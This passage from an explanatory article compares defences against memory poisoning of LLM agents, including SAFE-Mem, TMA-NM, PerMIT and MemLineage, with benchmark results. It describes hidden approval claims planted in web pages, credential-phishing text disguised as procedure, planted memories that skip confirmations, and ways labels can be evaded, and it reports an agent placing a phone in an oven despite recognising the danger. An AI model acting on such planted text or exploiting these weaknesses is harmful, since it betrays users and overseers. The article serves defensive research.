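and a panel would almost always side with the attacker. Reviewing a memory is a different task from approving a command, so 13.6% is only a warning about the 60%. PerMIT also counts approvals as evidence of trust, whereas *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

A model could confirm memories instead of a person. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, and its performance did not decline over a session. In a separate test, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. But a model that confirms memories has to read hostile text, and it may follow instructions in that text. PerMIT's theorems do not cover the accuracy of such a model.

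### Can a person judge a lesson from its text?

People may read lessons more carefully than commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, and a lesson in ordinary language looks more like a plan than like a shell command. However, a user can reject a plan because it is a poor solution, which takes less insight than recognising a well-written lesson as an attack.

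PerMIT proposes that before approving a summary, the user should check it against the sources it cites and then decide whether it should inform the planner's reasoning. For the travel-desk lesson, the user would have to go back to the error message from the failed booking. Users who did this for every lesson would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save them.

People may not think to read the instructions. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class activity on whether to authorise agent skills. Only one of the 11 respondents mentioned reading a skill's instructions when asked what they would check. After the activity, one student observed that the code can be harmless while the instructions describe dangerous behaviour.

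A careful reader can also fail to foresee what a lesson will enable an agent to do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested five fairly small models on harmful requests, with and without skills written for legitimate tasks. The skills, which contained no harmful aims or unsafe instructions, raised accuracy on legitimate tasks by 10.3 points on average. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by 10.3 points, or 12.7 points when experts had written the skills. One agent had refused to microwave a phone, but once it had general guidance to follow, it put the phone in the oven and turned the oven on, although it recognised the danger.

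In that study, the harmful aim came from the request, which a memory attacker usually does not control. The study still shows that a lesson's effects are hard to predict from its text, because the danger arose only when the agent combined harmless steps with a later request. Checking each proposed action worked better. It lowered the share of unsafe runs by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of the gain in accuracy.

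Approval authorises different things in different systems. Once a Prudentia user endorses a text, the agent can act on it without needing further approval because of its untrusted source. Approval in PerMIT is narrower. Approving a text for reasoning lets it shape plans, but sensitive tools still check each value. The planner can also put the approved text into a web search or another tool that only reads data, unless the developer turns on an optional check.

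PerMIT's approvals also outlast the situation in which the user gave them. Each covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, the date or the other values in the call. Suppose a user approves Dana's address for an email about invoices and, weeks later, approves a salary list as the body of an email to the payroll office. The agent can then send the salary list to Dana without asking, because the user has approved both values for the email tool. An approved lesson, such as one stating that Dana checks all payments, could lead it to do so.

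*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that links each request to the earlier steps and shows their combined consequence. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that someone could review related memories together and give the combined text a new approval, but they have not tested this. Their approvals also don't expire, so if Lee takes over from Dana, the planner can keep using Dana's address until someone deletes it.

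## Can a memory be trusted for some uses and not for others?

A system can let the planner read an untrusted memory but limit what the memory may be used for. This is looser than using opaque references or confirmation screens, which keep untrusted text away from the planner, at least until somebody approves it. An email announcing that Lee now approves invoices could then help answer a question about the email, but it could not redirect an invoice. A crude version blocks all outgoing email once the planner has read untrusted text, and FIDES does something similar when its planner opens a variable. Newer systems decide separately what each memory may be used for.

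### Five kinds of claim

SAFE-Mem (Li et al., October 2026) splits what an agent reads into single-statement claims. A model assigns each claim one of five kinds, ordered by how much of the agent's behaviour the claim would control.

| Level | Kind | What the claim does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description | Reports what a source contained | The review ranks this product first |
| 2 | Attribute | States a fact about someone or something | Priya works in Leeds |
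| 3 | Preference | Guides choices made for a person | The user likes the aisle |
| 4 | Rule | Applies whenever its condition holds | Every booking needs an approval number |
| 5 | Permission | Settles what the agent may do or whom it may trust | The team has approved this supplier |

A claim also has an authority, the highest kind that its source can establish. The user's own words have authority 5. Web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs have authority 1, whatever they contain. In a conversation, another participant's words have authority 2, and only over that participant. The claim then serves at the lower of the two numbers:

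level = min(kind, authority)

When the user makes a request later, a model reads the request alone and decides which kind of claim an answer needs. The software admits a claim only if

level ≥ need

For any need above 1, the claim's authority must also cover the person the request is about. The software applies this filter before it searches, so an inadmissible claim cannot take one of the four places in the results.

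Labels carry over into new memories. If a web page was in the model's context when it extracted a claim, the claim gets the page's low authority, and any answer written with that claim in context is stored at the same level. Cerruti and colleagues found evidence that an agent's own writing needs this kind of restriction. When they fed action logs back into agents' memories, the models that maintained the memories created 171 permission records that cited only the logs, compared with 4 in a control.

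### One web page and two requests

In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to remember that her team buys only EU-hosted services. In the same message, she pastes in a review of password managers and asks for a summary. The review contains a hidden statement that her team has approved a product called LockNest.

The EU requirement is a rule in Alice's own words, so its level is min(4, 5) = 4. The LockNest approval is worded as a permission but comes from a web page, so its level is min(5, 1) = 1.

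Three weeks later, Alice asks what was in the review. Answering needs only a description, so the assistant can tell her that the review ranks LockNest first and describes it as approved by her team. If she asks which password manager to roll out, the answer needs a preference, at level 3. The software withholds the LockNest claim but allows the EU requirement, so the assistant recommends an EU-hosted product.

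SAFE-Mem checks again when the agent calls a tool. If the call contains an identifier, such as an account number, that is missing from the user's request, SAFE-Mem looks for it in the retrieved claims. It blocks the call if the identifier appears only in claims below the level the request needs, or below level 2 if the request needs only a description. The agent therefore cannot send a payment to an account number found only in a web page.

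Li and colleagues tested this check on an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing and running code. An attacker who shared the agent's memory with the victim had planted reasoning that swapped one patient's records for another's. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the check blocked it every time. When the researchers removed the limit on whose requests a claim could serve, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Judging from the percentages, the test probably used only about 30 questions.

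When a user makes a request such as "keep the settings in this document", SAFE-Mem raises the level of the relevant claims, but only to the kind the user asked for, so a request to save a preference cannot create a permission. Unlike PerMIT, SAFE-Mem does not first show the user the exact text, so an attacker who wrote a preference into that document could get it accepted without the user reading it.

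### What MPBench measures

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a benchmark from Dash, Ge and colleagues' *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). Each attack case gives an agent a task and plants a false memory in something it reads, such as an email or a file. A model checks whether the planted content reached the agent's memory, and a later session on a related subject tests whether it affects the agent.

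Some of the planted text looks like ordinary information. One document describes re-entering credentials at an outside address as standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. The best of four injection detectors caught 84.4% of attacks with explicit signals, but only 42.5% of attacks without them, such as this one.

Dash and colleagues ran the attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model in both. The planted content reached memory in 34.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.7% on Hermes. For each class of attack, the overall success rate is the storage rate multiplied by the rate of later influence. It averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. OpenClaw's model has to search for a memory before it can use one, while Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session. Those habits should make memory more helpful, but they also made Hermes easier to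 poison.

Li and colleagues put all the cases into one user's memory and scored the agent's answers to later requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. They also measured how often the agent recalled what users had explicitly asked it to remember, and how often it avoided presenting a suggestion in a document as a fact about the user. The results below are for GPT-5.6-terra.

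| Defence | Attack success rate | Requested memories recalled | Suggestions not presented as facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 72.3% | 35.3% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

SAFE-Mem recalled more than the undefended agent, apparently because of its filter. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same memory system recalled 71.1% of requested memories without the filter and 84.3% with it. The filter probably kept untrusted claims from crowding out what the user had asked for. The result in the last column is weaker, since the agent still turned about half of the harmless suggestions into facts about the user.

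Attackers who knew the design gained little. Li and colleagues rewrote the attacks to impersonate the user or to ask the agent to remember the planted text, among other changes. The strongest rewrite raised the attack success rate against undefended agents by up to 20 points, depending on the model, but the rate against SAFE-Mem never changed by more than 1.4 points.

The filter slightly lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, GPT-5.6-terra answered 61.3% correctly with the filter and 64.9% without it. Accuracy may fall more on questions about preferences. On LongMemEval, SAFE-Mem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2%, but the model answered 5 of the 30 preference questions correctly, down from 10.

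### Tying authority to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) proposes TMA-NM, which restricts an agent's actions but not its answers. The agent may read and repeat any memory. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, the software checks where the value that matters most for security, such as the payee, came from. If it came from an untrusted memory, the action needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a new authorization from the user.

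When the agent saves a memory, the software records its origin based on the channel it arrived through. Paraphrasing the text or passing it through a trusted tool does not change that origin. Planting the same claim on several web pages does not make it more trusted, because untrusted copies never count as confirmation.

A user's authorization covers one action, including the value and the amount, and expires after use. PerMIT's approvals, by contrast, do not expire.

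The two confirming sources must be independent. In a test where an attacker controlled two sources run by the same provider, 67% of attacks succeeded when the software counted them separately and none when it counted them as one. An attacker who controlled two independent sources still succeeded 67% of the time.

Louck reproduced four published attack methods on eight models. TMA-NM blocked all 1,152 attacks, while 38.2% succeeded against an undefended agent. Agents completed 264 of 384 benign tasks with or without TMA-NM. In a separate test, utility fell from 96% to 77% when Louck removed the option of confirming untrusted values, so some legitimate work depended on that option.

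It is unclear how often two trusted sources would be available. A company's supplier register and its bank might both confirm a payee, but probably no two such sources know a friend's new address. In that case the user has to confirm the action, which can lead to approval fatigue.

### Why the two tests of TMA-NM disagree

Louck found no loss of utility in tests, while Li and colleagues found that recall fell to 9.6%. They tested different rules and measured different things.

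In Louck's design, the agent can still read an untrusted memory, and a loss occurs only when the software blocks a legitimate action. Li and colleagues ran a strict version that withheld every memory derived from outside content, even when the agent was only writing an answer. Most of MPBench's requests to remember something come with a document or web page. The model reads both when it writes the memory, so the strict version treats the whole memory as untrusted, including any part the user typed. SAFE-Mem avoids this loss by extracting the requested claim from the user's sentences alone.

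Li and colleagues also tried a looser version, closer to Louck's description, that controlled only security-relevant values. With Qwen3.8-Flash, it recalled 76.3% of requested memories, almost as many as the undefended agent's 78.3%. But 35.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 41.1% without a defence. In many of the successful attacks, the agent's answer endorsed the attacker's claim, an outcome Louck explicitly leaves out of scope. The 9.6% therefore reflects the effect of withholding whole memories, and is weak evidence about TMA-NM as Louck designed it.

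### Labels for sessions and for single memories

A system can lose even more if it applies the strictest labels from any input to everything in the session. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses labels for secrecy as well as trust, describes a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. The email makes the whole session secret and the web page makes it untrusted, so the agent can't act on the harmless preference or share the public excerpt.

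A simple calculation shows how quickly such losses grow. Suppose a session has 20 inputs and each has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted. The chance that all 20 are trusted is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A system that labels whole sessions would then distrust everything from 88% of them, although 90% of the inputs are trustworthy.

Labelling each memory separately avoids this, but the software must work out which inputs support which memory. Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text that obscures these links, so that a memory gets a label that is too permissive. Labels on whole sessions do not have this weakness. Separate labels can also still be too coarse, as with the caterer's record that the source filter deleted.

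MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou, addresses the boundary problem by estimating how strongly each earlier memory influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new memory inherits an earlier memory's untrusted label only if that memory's influence exceeds a threshold. The agent can still recall memories labeled untrusted, but the software checks where the arguments of sensitive tool calls came from.

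Ouyang and Hou compared this check with labelling the whole context, using 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information. Labelling the whole context blocked all 13 actions. The check let 9 go ahead, sometimes by replacing an attacker's value with a trusted one, such as the account number on a genuine bill, and it kept out all 13 of the attacker's values.

However, the label can disappear through repeated rewriting. In one example, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewrite. At the fifth rewrite it is

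0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the software treats the new memory as trusted. The same happens if the software fails to record the link at all. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, but in Ouyang and Hou's analysis it also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly.

### What the planner's reading costs

Under the strict rule, changing an untrusted memory cannot change the plan. Systems that let the planner read such memories give a weaker guarantee. SAFE-Mem prevents a low-level claim from being used to answer a higher-level request and checks certain identifiers, while TMA-NM checks the values in consequential actions. Neither ensures that the rest of the plan would be the same without the hostile text.

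If the user asks what was in the email that tells Marvin to delete all of the user's mail, SAFE-Mem admits the claim as a description, and a model that can call tools reads it. The claim is marked to be treated only as a report. But a call that deletes all mail may contain no identifier, in which case the software finds nothing to refuse. The mail is then safe only if the model follows the marker.

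Li and colleagues tested how reliable such markers are by showing the model inadmissible claims marked as descriptions instead of withholding them. The attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. The markers worked better with GPT-5.6-terra, the stronger model, but still failed sometimes.

TMA-NM appears to have a similar gap when a memory causes the agent to skip a step. Suppose an attacker plants a memory that the user no longer wants to be asked before non-refundable purchases. Without asking, the agent books the flight the user requested. Every value in the booking came from the user, so a check on values would let it through.

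SAFE-Mem also depends on a model to judge what each request needs. If the model treats a request for a decision as a request for a report, hostile claims can enter. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels 94.0% of the time on whether a request needs more than a description, and GPT-4o-mini agreed 85.3% of the time. An attacker can't influence this judgement directly, because the model reads only the user's request. A long task is harder to classify, since it may need a report at one step and a rule at the next. Li and colleagues leave classifying each step separately to future work.

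### Which uses of memory come back

Applied to memories that came from emails or web pages and that nobody has endorsed, the two systems' rules have quite different effects.

| What the memory would do | SAFE-Mem | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about its source | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fill a sensitive tool argument, such as a payee | Refused | Needs two trusted sources or the user |
| Add a condition to the plan | Refused | Allowed |
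| Add a step to the plan | Refused | Allowed, unless the step uses a sensitive value from the memory |

SAFE-Mem would withhold all three memories behind the London booking. The aisle preference came from airline confirmations, so its level is 1, but "book my usual" needs a preference at level 3. Here SAFE-Mem gives the user less than a Dual LLM agent, which could pass the seat to the booking tool as an opaque reference. The lesson about the travel desk is a rule, and its level is also too low. The user can still recover it by asking what went wrong last time, reading the answer and telling the agent to remember the extra step. That takes less effort than writing the lesson unaided, but the user has to think to ask.

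A planner under TMA-NM could read all three memories and write the full booking program. It could choose an aisle seat, ask about the non-refundable fare and contact the travel desk, provided the desk's address came from a trusted source. A hostile memory could also influence these same parts of the plan.

The email about Lee shows another advantage of letting the planner read memories from untrusted sources. SAFE-Mem would treat the email as a description, so the invoices would keep going to Dana. Under TMA-NM, the planner could read the email and try to send the next invoice to Lee. Since the new address came from an untrusted source, the software would ask the user to confirm it, so the user would at least learn that something had changed.
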